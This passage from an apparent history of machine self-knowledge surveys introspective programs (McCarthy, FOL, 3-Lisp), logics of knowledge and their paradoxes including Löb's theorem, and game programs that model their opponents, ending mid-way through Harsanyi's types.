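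McCarthy makes a related point about free will in the 1979 paper. He argues that to choose intelligently, a program must treat its own choices as open. It must also treat another program's choices as open unless it knows the details of how that program is built and its present state.

His essay *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) explains these ideas to a general audience, mostly with examples of helpful machines such as bank tellers and heating systems. It says that a machine "tries" to do something when it has several ways of reaching a goal, perhaps including some the observer doesn't know about. The word would also be useful for describing a rival, because a program can expect its rival to try to win even if it doesn't know which move the rival will make.

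### What a program needs to know about itself

In his 1983 essay, McCarthy divided human self-consciousness into at least three parts. The first is facts about one's body as a physical object, which let a person apply what they know about falling objects to themselves. The second is the ability to observe one's own mental processes and to have beliefs and wishes about them, such as wishing one didn't want a cigarette. The third is facts about oneself as one being among others with beliefs and wants. He thought some of this was easy to program and that many programs were best described as partially self-conscious. The 1979 paper had a lower standard, counting a machine that can constantly observe or control many quantities, such as the positions of its joints, as having the most primitive form of self-consciousness.

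In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), McCarthy offered the first pieces of a logical language in which a robot could record facts about its own state of mind. A review from the same year, *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), lists some of these facts. A robot should be able to observe its power supply and the positions of its limbs, keep a journal of what it has done and believed, and notice what it intends to do, so that it can ignore possibilities its intentions rule out. It should also be able to answer "Why don't I believe P?"

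One of the hardest things for such a robot to establish is that it does not know something. If it knows Mary's number, it can find the number in memory or deduce it. To conclude that it does not know the number, it must show that no digits for Mary follow from its memory. In ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so showing that even one sentence does not follow would also show that the robot's memory is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

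McCarthy avoided this problem with another idea of Gödel's, relative consistency. The robot proves only that if its memory is consistent, a given sentence does not follow from it. Suppose nothing in the memory distinguishes one possible phone number for Mary from another. Then any consistent way of filling in the missing facts with 333-3333 as her number can be turned into another with 444-4444. Neither number follows, so the robot can reasonably conclude that it has to ask someone.

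Schubert prefers a more limited test. His robot runs a retrieval procedure that always finishes quickly, and reports that it does not know something if the procedure does not find it. Asked whether 76543 is prime, the robot first says that it does not immediately know, then does the calculation and says that it is. The test avoids the difficulty with Gödel's theorem because it only covers what the robot can retrieve at the moment. For the same reason, a robot that reports not knowing something might still find the answer by thinking longer.

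Schubert also describes a robot that has to say whether anyone telephoned while its owner was out. Remembering no call doesn't settle the question, because the robot might have been out of earshot. It reasons that it hears the phone whenever it is awake and nearby, that it remembers calls for several days, and that, according to its log, it was awake and nearby the whole time. Since it remembers no call, it concludes that there was none. The robot uses a model of itself to reach a conclusion about the outside world. If the conclusion is wrong, its owner can check which of these assumptions failed.

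In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), McCarthy similarly thought that some facts about a machine's own awareness would be more useful to it than others. It would be quite useful, for example, for the machine to know that it will be aware when its battery is low or, if a sensor breaks, that its battery could be low without its being aware. He thought "I am aware that I am aware" had little use by itself.

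### FOL, a logic that can reason about its own proofs

In 1980 Richard Weyhrauch, a colleague of McCarthy's at Stanford, described a system he had built that could represent and use facts about its own reasoning. He called it FOL, for first-order logic. A theory in FOL contains a formal language and a set of facts, and it can attach symbols of the language to computer code. For example, if a user attaches the plus sign to an addition routine, FOL can compute that 2 + 3 is 5 by running the routine instead of deriving the answer from axioms.

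One of FOL's theories, META, is about theories. Its objects are formulas and proofs, and its symbols are attached to the routines and data that FOL uses to handle them. To check in META whether a formula has the form "p and q", FOL runs the same code that it uses for its own work. META's account of the system is therefore accurate in this respect without anyone having to keep a separate description up to date.

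A rule called a reflection principle connects META with the theory it describes. For example, if a user has proved in META that "q and p" is a theorem of a theory whenever "p and q" is, FOL can use this result in four steps.

1. The lower theory contains the theorem "the door is shut and the light is on".
2. FOL moves up to META, which treats that theorem as an object and finds that it has the form "p and q".
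3. META constructs the formula "the light is on and the door is shut", and concludes that this is also a theorem of the lower theory.
4. FOL moves back down and adds the new formula to the lower theory as a fact.

The gain is small in this example, but a user can prove a general result about a type of long calculation once and then apply it in a single step. FOL also meets part of McCarthy's requirement, because it can represent facts about its own theorems and draw further conclusions from them. It can hold several theories side by side, so a programmer could in principle write one for each rival, though someone would still have to supply the facts about what each rival believes.

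### 3-Lisp and the tower of interpreters

Brian Cantwell Smith presented 3-Lisp between 1982, when he completed his doctoral thesis at MIT, and 1984. It is a version of Lisp in which a running program can inspect and change its own computation. He insisted that the program's description of itself must be causally connected to the computation it describes, so that a change to either one changes the other. Von Neumann's tape does not meet this requirement, because damage to the tape leaves the parent machine unchanged.

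Lisp programs run on an interpreter, which works through a program one expression at a time. The following program, in a simplified version of the notation, is meant to dial Mary if it has her number and otherwise call the operator:

```
(if (known? marys-phone)
    (dial marys-phone)
    (ask-operator))
```

An ordinary procedure such as `dial` receives the value of its argument, here a string of digits. `known?` can't be an ordinary procedure, because it has to work when there is no value to receive. A 3-Lisp programmer can solve this by making `known?` a reflective procedure. If the program has no number for Mary, it runs as follows.

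1. The interpreter reaches `(known? marys-phone)`. With an ordinary procedure, it would now look up the value of `marys-phone` and stop with an error.
2. The interpreter finds that `known?` is reflective, so it hands over the expression `marys-phone` as it stands. It also hands over the environment, which is the table of names and values in force at that point, and the continuation, a procedure that carries on with the rest of the program once it gets an answer.
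3. The code of `known?` now runs as though it were part of the interpreter. It looks for `marys-phone` in the environment and finds no value.
4. It calls the continuation with the answer "false", and the program goes on to ask the operator.

A reflective procedure can change a running program as well as inspect it. It could add Mary's number to the environment, so that the program would have it when it resumed. It could also discard the continuation, which would stop the program, or save the continuation and resume the program later.

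`dial` receives the digits of a telephone number, while `known?` receives the expression that stands for them. This resembles McCarthy's distinction between a number and the concept of a number. But `known?` only checks whether a name has a value in a table. A program with no entry for Mary might still be able to deduce her number from the fact that she shares a telephone with Mike.

Reflective procedures also need an interpreter. In Smith's design, the interpreter for an ordinary program at level 1 is a 3-Lisp program at level 2, which needs an interpreter at level 3, and so on without end. The code of `known?` runs at level 2, and if it calls another reflective procedure, that one runs at level 3. A computer that tried to start every level would never get to the user's program.

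Jim des Rivières and Smith explained in 1984 how to run this infinite tower on a finite machine. At any moment, only a finite number of levels have done anything unusual. All the levels above them are running the standard interpreter in the standard way, so the implementation doesn't have to run them. It can work out the state of any of those levels if it needs to.

The implementation therefore starts with a single interpreter, written in another language, that behaves as the level 2 program would. When the user's program calls a reflective procedure, the implementation creates the environment and continuation that level 2 would have had at that point and runs the procedure there. When the procedure returns control to the standard interpreter, the implementation goes back to level 1 and records where level 2 stopped. A program that reflects three levels deep needs only three steps up, but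 a program that keeps moving up a level without end will never finish.

The penny-matching programs that simulate each other can't use the same method, because each simulated copy has to make a choice that the copy above it needs. The method works for Smith's tower because the implementer already knows what its unused levels do.

### Why McCarthy still thought something was missing in 2004

FOL and 3-Lisp showed that programs can have accurate and usable representations of their own workings. McCarthy's 2004 notes mention neither system. He wrote in them that the kinds of self-awareness he was proposing would need programming facilities "whose nature may be presently unknown".

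McCarthy was thinking of programs that carry on an activity for a long time. His human example was Pat, who is driving to work out of habit when he realizes that he needs cigarettes and is about to pass a shop that sells them, so he stops. In a computer, one program might drive the car while a higher-level program monitored the first and changed what it was doing. McCarthy thought the hardware for this already existed, since a clock can interrupt one program at regular intervals and start another. After what he called a cursory glance at C, Ada, Java and Forth, he concluded that their facilities for interrupts suited simpler tasks, such as passing data from a device to a program. Lisp and Smalltalk could handle interrupts but had no standard way of doing so.

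A harder problem is deciding what the higher-level program should look for. McCarthy wanted programs to observe their intentions, hopes and fears, because these can last for years while the states of a brain or computer change constantly. A 3-Lisp program can inspect its environment and continuation, which describe the state of a computation at one moment. The higher-level program could use them to find out which instruction comes next, but not that the car is on its way to work, unless the driving program happened to store that fact in a recognizable form. McCarthy could not find a good equivalent in a computer program for Pat's sudden need for cigarettes. He said that his own examples didn't quite work, including one of a program that watches a theorem prover and restarts it if too many of its results are redundant.

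McCarthy had identified the same gap in 1979. A computer can read its entire memory, so introspection should in principle be easier for programs than for people, but he noted that programmers did not yet know how to make a program examine itself usefully.

McCarthy offered the 2004 claim as an opinion, "subject to correction", and a quick look at four languages is thin support for it. He expected ordinary machine language to be enough to implement the missing facilities, whatever they turned out to be. He was more definite about an existing feature of Lisp, which represents programs as data that other programs can take apart. He thought programs that examine themselves would probably need this feature, and that the designers of more recent languages had been wrong to abandon it.

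## Logics of knowledge and belief, and their paradoxes, 1960 to 1990

McCarthy's notation could record that Pat knows Mike's telephone number, but a program also needs axioms about what follows from such facts. Philosophers had been looking for these axioms before McCarthy's 1979 paper. *Wheres the bridge Epistemology and Epistemic logic* (2012) notes that some are obvious. For example, anyone who knows "p and q" also knows q. Early work lacked a semantics, an account of what makes a statement about knowledge true. In the 1950s logicians developed one for modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", and the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka adapted their ideas in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962).

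### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Hintikka's logic has an operator for "a knows that p", written `K_a p`. An agent's information usually leaves open several ways the world might be, called possible worlds. The agent knows p if p is true in all of them. Before the coins are revealed in matching pennies, the matcher's possible worlds include some where the other coin shows heads and some where it shows tails. The matcher therefore doesn't know that the coin shows heads, but does know that it shows heads or tails.

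Like "not", the operator goes in front of a sentence to make a new sentence. Another operator can then go in front of the new sentence, so `K_a K_b p` means that a knows that b knows p.

The best-known logic of this kind is S5. *Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis 1988) gives its axioms, written here with → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not".

| Principle | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | `K_a(p → q) → (K_a p → K_a q)` | Agents draw conclusions from what they know |
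| Truth | `K_a p → p` | What an agent knows is true |
| Negative introspection | `¬K_a p → K_a ¬K_a p` | Agents know what they don't know |

S5 also has a rule called necessitation, under which every agent knows whatever the logic proves. Together, this rule and S5's axioms imply positive introspection: if agents know something, they know that they know it. Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection, since people can fail to know something without realizing it. Logics of belief drop the truth axiom because beliefs can be false.

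### The muddy children

The muddy children puzzle shows how a logic of knowledge represents agents who reason about each other. McCarthy used a similar puzzle, about three wise men, to test formal languages for knowledge.

Ann, Ben and Cal have been playing outside. Ann and Ben have mud on their foreheads and Cal does not. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father tells all three that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks several times which of them know whether they are muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time.

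We can write each possible world as three digits for Ann, Ben and Cal, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. The actual world is 110.

| What has happened | Worlds that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| The father speaks | 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| No child knows | 011, 101, 110, 111 |
| Ann and Ben know, Cal does not | 110 |

The father's statement gives Ann new information, even though all three children can already see mud on someone. She can't tell whether she and Ben are both muddy (110) or only Ben is (010). In 010, Ben would see two clean faces and could not rule out that no one is muddy (000). So before the father speaks, Ann doesn't know that Ben knows someone is muddy. Afterwards she does, because she knows that Ben heard the statement too.

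If only one child were muddy, that child would see two clean faces and know the answer to the first question. When no child knows, all three can rule out the worlds with a single muddy child. That leaves Ann with only 110, so she answers the second question that she is muddy, and Ben does the same by the same reasoning. Cal still can't tell 110 from 111. But in 111 nobody would have known by the second question, so Cal learns from their answers that the world is 110.

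### Two costs of the operator

Ann's reasoning relies on Ben having drawn every conclusion he could. Suppose instead that only Ben is muddy. He should work this out at the first question, but he is slow and answers that he doesn't know. Ann sees mud only on Ben, so she will wrongly conclude that she is muddy too.

Standard epistemic logic cannot represent an agent that reasons slowly, because it assumes that agents know every logical consequence of what they know, a property called logical omniscience. If q follows from p, the logic proves p → q. By necessitation every agent knows p → q, and by distribution every agent who knows p also knows q. A rival that knows a program's code and the rules for running it would therefore already know the program's output, even if the program took a century to run.

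Hintikka accepted that his logic was an idealization. In a passage quoted in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* (Grim, 1988), he said it applied directly only to a world in which everyone follows up the consequences of what they know.

The second drawback is that the language can't express general claims about what an agent believes. An operator must be applied to a particular sentence, not to a variable standing for one. A program can record that its rival believes the match has ten rounds and that this is false, but it can't record that its rival has some false belief without specifying which one. It also can't state that everything its rival believes came from watching earlier games.

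Perlis argued in *Languages with Self-Reference I* (1985) that a program also needs such general statements about itself. Suppose a program learns that something it believed is false. If it remembers having believed it, it should be able to conclude that not all its beliefs were true then, and that some may be false now. If it merely deletes the old belief, it has no basis for this conclusion.

One way to avoid these paradoxes is to sort sentences into levels and let each sentence mention only sentences at lower levels. Perlis objected that someone who thinks John has a false belief usually doesn't know the belief's level. To say that the belief is "at some level", the language would need a variable that ranges over all the levels, which the scheme rules out.

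### Knowledge as a predicate of sentences

The alternative is to treat "believes" as a predicate, a word that applies to things as "is red" does. In this case the things are sentences, and the language refers to them by putting them in quotation marks. Because a variable can stand for any sentence, "my rival has a false belief" is now easy to write:

```
there is an x such that Bel(rival, x) and not True(x)
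```

This also deals with Mike's telephone number. In `Bel(pat, 'telephone(mike) = 333-3333')`, the whole quoted sentence is a single name. Ordinary logic allows a term to be replaced with an equal one only where the term is used rather than quoted, so `mike` can't be changed to `mary` inside the quotation marks. According to Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, researchers in artificial intelligence also liked the approach because it lets agents express stronger beliefs about their own beliefs.

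But a language that can name its own sentences can also contain sentences that refer to themselves. The *diagonal lemma* makes this precise. Let B(x) be any formula with one variable, such as "the agent knows x". If a system includes basic arithmetic, or can manipulate text in equivalent ways, it proves G ↔ B('G') for some sentence G, where ↔ means "if and only if". The proof resembles that of Kleene's recursion theorem.

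1. If x is the name of a formula with one variable, let d(x) be the name of the sentence we get by putting the formula's own name in place of its variable.
2. Let F(x) be the formula B(d(x)).
3. Let G be the sentence F('F'). By step 2, G is equivalent to B(d('F')). By step 1, d('F') is the name of F('F'), which is G. Therefore G ↔ B('G').

### The paradox of the knower

In 1960 the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague used a sentence of this kind to simplify an older puzzle. In that puzzle, a teacher announces that there will be a test next week, on a day the students won't know in advance. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would know. They then rule out Thursday for the same reason, and so on until no day is left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* finds the same backward elimination in German folktales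 dating to 1756.

Kaplan and Montague reduced the puzzle to a single sentence S, which is equivalent to "the agent knows that S is false". They made three assumptions about knowledge, which McCarthy called desirable axioms in a 1981 note, *axiomatizing knowledge using consistency* (1981):

- **Truth:** `Know('p') → p`
- **Knowledge of truth:** `Know('Know('p') → p')`
- **Closure:** if q is derivable from p, then `Know('p') → Know('q')`

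The contradiction takes eight lines, here adapted from Grim's presentation.

1. `S ↔ Know('¬S')`. The diagonal lemma provides this sentence.
2. `Know('¬S') → ¬S`. This is the truth assumption, with ¬S as p.
3. `S → ¬S`. By line 1, S implies `Know('¬S')`, which by line 2 implies ¬S.
4. `¬S`. A sentence that implies its own negation is false.
5. ¬S is derivable from line 2. Lines 3 and 4 used only line 2 and line 1, and arithmetic alone proves line 1.
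6. The agent knows line 2, by the second assumption.
7. `Know('¬S')`. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by closure.
8. `S`. This follows from lines 1 and 7, and it contradicts line 4.

Closure is unrealistic because nobody knows every consequence of what they know, but the derivation uses it only once, for a two-step proof. To escape the paradox by limiting an agent's reasoning, we would have to deny that the agent could follow those two steps. Grim adds that the paradox undermines the usual defence of omniscient agents as an idealization, because it is logically impossible for even an ideal knower to satisfy all three assumptions.

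Another response is that people know propositions, not sentences. McCarthy's 1979 notation treats propositions as objects. Grim argues that this doesn't help if the language can also state which proposition each sentence expresses. We can then define a predicate of sentences, "expresses a known proposition", and the eight lines work for it too.

Montague showed in 1963 that a shorter list of assumptions also leads to a contradiction. He kept the truth assumption and replaced the other two with a form of necessitation, the rule that the agent knows whatever the system proves. Perlis gives a short proof of a close variant. Let R be equivalent to "the agent does not know R". If the agent knew R, then R would be true, so the agent would not know it. The system has therefore proved that the agent does not know R, and so has proved R. By the rule, the agent knows R, which contradicts what the system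 has just proved.

*Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes both results as generalizations of Alfred Tarski's theorem about truth. Tarski had shown that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can have a truth predicate for which `True('p') ↔ p` holds for every sentence p of its own language. S5 keeps both of Montague's principles but stays consistent because, in its usual form, it can't construct a sentence like R. Many researchers therefore went back to operators.

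### Beliefs that lead to every other belief

Knowledge has to be true, so one might hope that the trouble is confined to knowledge. In 1980 the philosopher Richmond Thomason showed that it also affects belief. He considered an agent that believes the basic laws of arithmetic and meets four conditions:

- If it believes p, it believes that it believes p.
- For every p, it believes "if I believe p, then p".
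- It believes every logically valid sentence.
- If it believes "if p then q" and also believes p, it believes q.

Such an agent believes every sentence, including contradictions. The proof is Montague's argument with the agent's beliefs in place of the system's theorems. Let R be equivalent to "I do not believe R". By the second condition, the agent believes that if it believes R, then R is true. It deduces that believing R would imply not believing R, so it concludes that it does not believe R. That conclusion is equivalent to R, so it believes R. By the first condition, it then believes that it believes R, which contradicts its earlier conclusion. From a contradiction it can deduce anything, including both that its rival will show heads and that its rival will show tails.

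None of the conditions requires any belief about the outside world to be true. The second condition, the agent's general confidence in its own beliefs, is the damaging one.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb had proved a stronger result about this sort of confidence in 1955. Write □p for "this system proves p". The system must meet three conditions, which standard systems of arithmetic do:

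- (a) If the system proves p, it proves □p.
- (b) It proves `□(p → q) → (□p → □q)`.
- (c) It proves `□p → □□p`.

*Löb's theorem* states that if such a system proves □p → p, then it proves p. Suppose it proves □p → p.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence A for which the system proves `A ↔ (□A → p)`.
2. By (a) it proves `□(A → (□A → p))`.
3. By two uses of (b) it proves `□A → (□□A → □p)`.
4. By (c) it proves `□A → □□A`, so with line 3 it proves `□A → □p`.
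5. Because it proves □p → p, it now proves `□A → p`.
6. By line 1 this is equivalent to A, so it proves A.
7. By (a) it proves □A, and with line 5 it proves p.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if I can prove p, then p" only for sentences p that it can prove anyway. For example, if it proved "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent program therefore cannot prove the principle for every p, although accepting it for every p would be a natural way for the program to trust its own proofs. Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency is a special case. Löb's theorem also explains why the program in Critch and colleagues' poll cooperates with its copy.

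The theorem limits what a program can prove about its own ignorance. Suppose a consistent penny-matching program could prove that it has no proof that its rival will show heads. It could then prove "if I have a proof that my rival will show heads, it will", because it has proved the first part false. By Löb's theorem it would then prove that its rival will show heads, and by condition (a) it would prove that it has such a proof, which contradicts what it proved first. The same difficulty affected McCarthy's robot when it tried to show that it didn't know Mary's number.

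A programmer can still give the program a new axiom, "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Perlis points out that "prove" here refers to proofs in the original system, which could not use the new axiom. The program can therefore assume that its earlier version was consistent, but it would need another axiom to assume the same of its present version, and so on.

### Ways out

Montague's solution was to return to operators. But operators are safe only in a language that cannot refer to its own sentences. Perlis proved that S5 becomes inconsistent if we add names for sentences and a truth predicate, even a restricted one that is consistent on its own. With these additions, "the agent knows that x is true" applies to any named sentence x, so it functions as a knowledge predicate. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, also argues that operators alone do not avoid the paradox.

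In 1986 Jim des Rivières, who had worked with Smith on 3-Lisp, and Hector Levesque defended the predicate instead. They observed that Montague had applied his principles to far more sentences than a modal logic contains. If the principles apply only to translations of modal formulas, the predicate version is as consistent as the modal one. A program can still write sentences that the modal logic cannot express, such as "my rival has a false belief", but the axioms about knowledge no longer apply to knowledge of those sentences.

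Perlis first restricted the truth predicate. His axiom is `True('p') ↔ p`, with every "not True('q')" on the right-hand side replaced by "True('not q')". He proved that this axiom can be added to any consistent theory in standard logic without creating a contradiction. This replacement makes no difference for ordinary sentences. For the sentence L, which is equivalent to "L is not true", the system proves both L and that L is not true, so "true" no longer covers everything the system can prove.

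Perlis gives an example in which two people create such a sentence by accident. Bill tells Sue that whatever John said about him is a lie. John had told Sue that she could trust what Bill says. If John was right, then Bill was right, so John was lying. If John was lying, and Sue takes "a lie" to mean "not true", then Bill was right, and so was John. Under Perlis's axiom, Sue can conclude without contradiction that neither statement is true. Neither statement refers directly to itself, and neither speaker could have seen the problem alone, so Sue can't avoid such cases by rejecting sentences that refer to themselves. Two programs that comment on each other's statements could run into the same problem.

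In his second paper, Perlis applied this to belief. In one theory, an agent believes exactly what it can prove, and it knows those of its beliefs that are true in the restricted sense. The agent can describe its beliefs about its beliefs, and its knowledge is always true. But if R is the sentence "I do not believe R", the agent can't prove that it knows "R or not R", although this is a logical truth.

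Another weakness of this theory is that its definition of belief fixes the agent's axioms and rules. Perlis illustrates the general difficulty with an agent that has exactly two beliefs. If it notices this and comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs", it has three, and the new one is false. The belief "I have at least two beliefs" would have remained true.

A second theory therefore leaves the definition of belief open. Its agent can accept particular statements of confidence, such as "if I believe I have an elder brother, then I have one". By Löb's theorem, an agent in the first theory can accept that statement only if it can already prove that it has an elder brother. But Perlis could guarantee the second theory's consistency only if these statements concern sentences that don't mention belief, so the agent loses most of its ability to reason about nested beliefs. He left open how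 far the advantages of the two theories could be combined. He also proved that no consistent agent of this kind can correctly decide, for every sentence in its language, whether it believes that sentence.

### Limited reasoners and perfect introspection

Kurt Konolige, in *A Deduction Model of Belief* (1986), was more concerned with logical omniscience. He gave each agent a set of basic sentences and its own inference rules, which may be incomplete. In his model, an agent believes whatever it can derive from its basic sentences with its own rules. If Ann used this model, she could represent Ben as lacking a rule he needs to work out that he is muddy, and she would then draw no conclusion from his first answer.

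Konolige's agents still believe everything their rules let them derive, however many steps it takes. Schubert avoided this by counting as beliefs only what his quick retrieval procedure returns, though the procedure may work out facts such as that Copenhagen is north of Rome. An agent can predict the beliefs of a like-minded agent by running its own procedure on what it thinks the other has stored. This method could fail against a rival with a different procedure.

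In Konolige's model, as Perlis describes it, one agent could reason about what another could derive, but not about what it could derive itself. Konolige's later work came closer to this kind of self-reasoning by recording what is provable at one level as a fact at the next.

Robert Moore's *autoepistemic logic* (1985) concerns an agent's reasoning about its own beliefs. Moore used an operator L, so that Lp means "I believe p". He started from a set of premises and asked which complete sets of beliefs a perfectly introspective agent could hold on the basis of them. Such a set, called a stable expansion, contains exactly what follows from three things:

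- the premises;
- Lp for every p in the set;
- ¬Lp for every p not in the set.

Moore's example is a man who reasons that if he had an elder brother, he would know about it. This premise alone does not imply that he has an elder brother, so the stable expansion contains "I do not believe that I have an elder brother". Together with the premise, this implies that he does not have one. If he later meets his elder brother, he adds this fact to his premises and no longer draws the conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

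The definition is circular, because the set appears in the description of what it must contain. A stable expansion is therefore a fixed point, like those for programs that copy or oppose each other, and it has similar problems. Let p be "my rival will cooperate". If the only premise is Lp → p, there are two stable expansions, one in which the agent believes its rival will cooperate and one in which it lacks that belief. The logic provides no way to choose between them.

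Now let p be "my rival will show heads", and suppose the rival can read the agent's beliefs and shows heads exactly when the agent does not believe p. The premise is p ↔ ¬Lp. If the agent's belief set contains p, it also contains Lp, which with the premise implies ¬p. If the set does not contain p, it contains ¬Lp, which with the premise implies p. There is therefore no stable expansion, so the logic permits no set of beliefs about this rival. Moore avoided sentences that refer to themselves, but a premise about a rival has the same effect as one.

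Perfect introspection is also impossible to compute in general. To add ¬Lp, an agent has to establish that p does not follow from its beliefs, and no procedure can do this for every p in a language as rich as standard logic. Moore's agent also can't state that some of its beliefs are false, because Moore represented belief with an operator.

### How much of the complaint remained

In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes asked for a language in which a program could express what it can find out about knowledge. By 1990, several languages could express that a rival has noticed a program's habits, that the rival knows the program has noticed this, and that the rival has some false belief. The paradoxes restrict what a program may accept about all sentences at once, but the program can still use these particular sentences. The paradoxes therefore give little support to the view that no language could express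 such ideas.

Löb's theorem is harder to dismiss because it applies to ordinary sentences as well as paradoxical ones. A program that reasons by proof can't use its present methods to justify full confidence in them, whatever notation it uses. But people manage without a proof that their own reasoning is sound, and a program could also rely on its record of past successes.

The more practical shortcoming is that most of these theories describe a fixed set of beliefs in an unchanging world. Perlis complained that standard logics such as S5 have no processes, mistakes, guesses, decisions, plans, goals or new information. A program that faces a rival needs to represent most of these. Even a perfect account of the rival's beliefs won't predict its next move without some account of its goals.

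## Rivals that model each other in games, 1967 to 2006

A game's payoffs describe a rival's goals, which logics of belief leave out. Even so, chess and checkers programs for a long time did not model the particular rival they faced. They used minimax search, which Shannon described for chess in 1950.

A minimax program looks ahead through the possible sequences of moves and scores each final position, with higher scores better for the program. It then works backwards, picking the move with the highest score at its own turns and assuming that the rival will pick the move with the lowest score at the rival's turns. If the scores are accurate, the program gets the best result it can guarantee against any rival.

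A drawback of minimax is that it plays a novice exactly as it plays an expert, as Carmel and Markovitch (1994) point out in *The M\* Algorithm*. Suppose a chess program can either give up a pawn or set a trap that would win the game against a novice but lose a knight to anyone who saw it. Minimax gives up the pawn against both kinds of opponent. According to *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games*, chess programs of the 1970s made a small allowance for the opponent, called a contempt factor. This model of the rival contained only the rival's strength. The programs accepted a draw against a stronger opponent even when slightly ahead, and declined one against a weaker opponent even when behind.

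### Search with a model of the opponent

Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, gave a game-playing program a model of its opponent. The model consists of the opponent's way of scoring positions and the opponent's own model of the program, which may in turn contain a model of the opponent, and so on. The innermost player has no model of its opponent and uses minimax. To choose a move, the program simulates the opponent's search, including the opponent's simulation of the program. The simulation always finishes because each model is one level shallower than the one that contains it.

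In *Beyond Minimax*, Sang and Chen (2008) work through a small game between players A and B. Each outcome is a pair of numbers. A wants the first to be high, and B wants the second to be low. A moves first, to R, S or T.

- At R, B chooses (4, 7) or (8, 9).
- At T, B chooses (9, 4) or (1, 5).
- At S, B can end the game at (2, 5) or move to U or V.
- At U, A moves to W, where B chooses (7, 4) or (11, 5), or to X, where B chooses (5, 6) or (10, 3).
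- At V, A moves to Y, where B chooses (3, 8) or (1, 9), or to Z, where B chooses (6, 7) or (2, 2).

| What the players know | A's first move | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's numbers | R | (4, 7) |
| A knows B's numbers | S | (10, 3) |
| Each knows the other's numbers, but not that the other knows | S | (3, 8) |
| As above, but A knows that B knows | T | (9, 4) |

When A doesn't know B's numbers, it assumes that B will try to keep A's number low, so R looks safest. When A knows B's numbers but B doesn't know A's, A can predict that B will go from S to U. A then moves to X, where B chooses (10, 3).

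When each knows the other's numbers, B also tries to exploit A. B models A as a minimax player who would go from V to Z, where B could choose (2, 2), so B moves from S to V. But A knows what B would choose at Z and moves to Y instead, where B's better option is (3, 8). Both players do worse than they did with minimax, because each has modelled the other as a player that doesn't model its opponent. A avoids this only in the last case, where its model is again one level deeper than B's.

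Even a correct model of an opponent can make a program play worse. In *Opponent-Model Search in Bao*, Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2004) ran tournaments in Bao, an East African board game in which players move stones between holes. They played 100 games for each pairing of five programs that scored positions differently. When they gave one side its opponent's exact scoring method, three of the five programs did better than with ordinary search and two did worse. All five improved when they used ordinary search but looked one more move ahead for each side.

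One cause is a program's errors in judging its own prospects. Suppose it rates a bad position as good for itself, while its opponent rates the position correctly. The opponent will allow that position, and the program's model of the opponent correctly predicts this, so the program plays toward it. A minimax program would expect the opponent to prevent it.

### Predicting a rival's prediction

In 1999 Darse Billings, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, organized a contest for programs that play rock-paper-scissors. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and programs did not know which opponent they were facing. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, but Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, warned entrants that a program using it would finish in the middle of the rankings. He said the field would include weak programs, which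 a random player cannot exploit.

The winner was Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor. It is named after a poison in *The Princess Bride*, where a character tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by guessing what the opponent expects him to guess. The program starts with several simple predictors. One counts the rival's past choices, and others look for earlier points in the match where the most recent moves also occurred. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* explains how the program uses a prediction, such as that the rival will play rock.

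1. If the rival has not foreseen this prediction, the program should play paper.
2. If the rival expects paper, it will play scissors, so the program should play rock.
3. If the rival expects rock, it will play paper, so the program should play scissors.
4. If the rival expects scissors, it will play rock, so the program should play paper again.

The regress therefore yields only three different strategies. Iocaine Powder gets three more by running the same predictor on its own past moves, which gives the move a rival using that predictor would predict. This forecast is a self-model, built entirely from evidence the rival also has. The program tracks how well each strategy would have done so far and plays the most successful one, so it needs no advance estimate of how many steps ahead its rival reasons.

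In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues replayed 43 programs from the contests, including 18 supplied by the organizers. Iocaine Powder gained an average of 255 points per 1,000 rounds. Only Greenberg, an extension of Iocaine Powder that won the second contest in 2000, had a higher average. No program beat Iocaine Powder by more than about 5 points. Random play averaged zero, and always playing rock lost about 610.

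The entrants also played in predictable patterns. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each entrant's next move, and it was right between 48 and 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Iocaine Powder did well by exploiting such patterns.

### Harsanyi's types

Game theorists had met the same regress in a more general form. If a player doesn't know a rival's payoffs or information, its best move depends on what it believes about them, on what it thinks the rival believes about those beliefs, and so on. In a three-part article published in 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to write down this infinite hierarchy of beliefs in a finite table.

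Harsanyi gave each player a set of possible *types*. A type stands for everything the player privately knows or believes, including its beliefs about the other player's type. For example, suppose a matcher tends to show heads. The mismatcher may or may not have noticed this, and the matcher may or may not suspect that the mismatcher has noticed. The table gives the probability of each combination of types.

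| | Mismatcher has noticed | Mismatcher has not noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher is suspicious | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Matcher is trusting | 0.1 | 0.4 |

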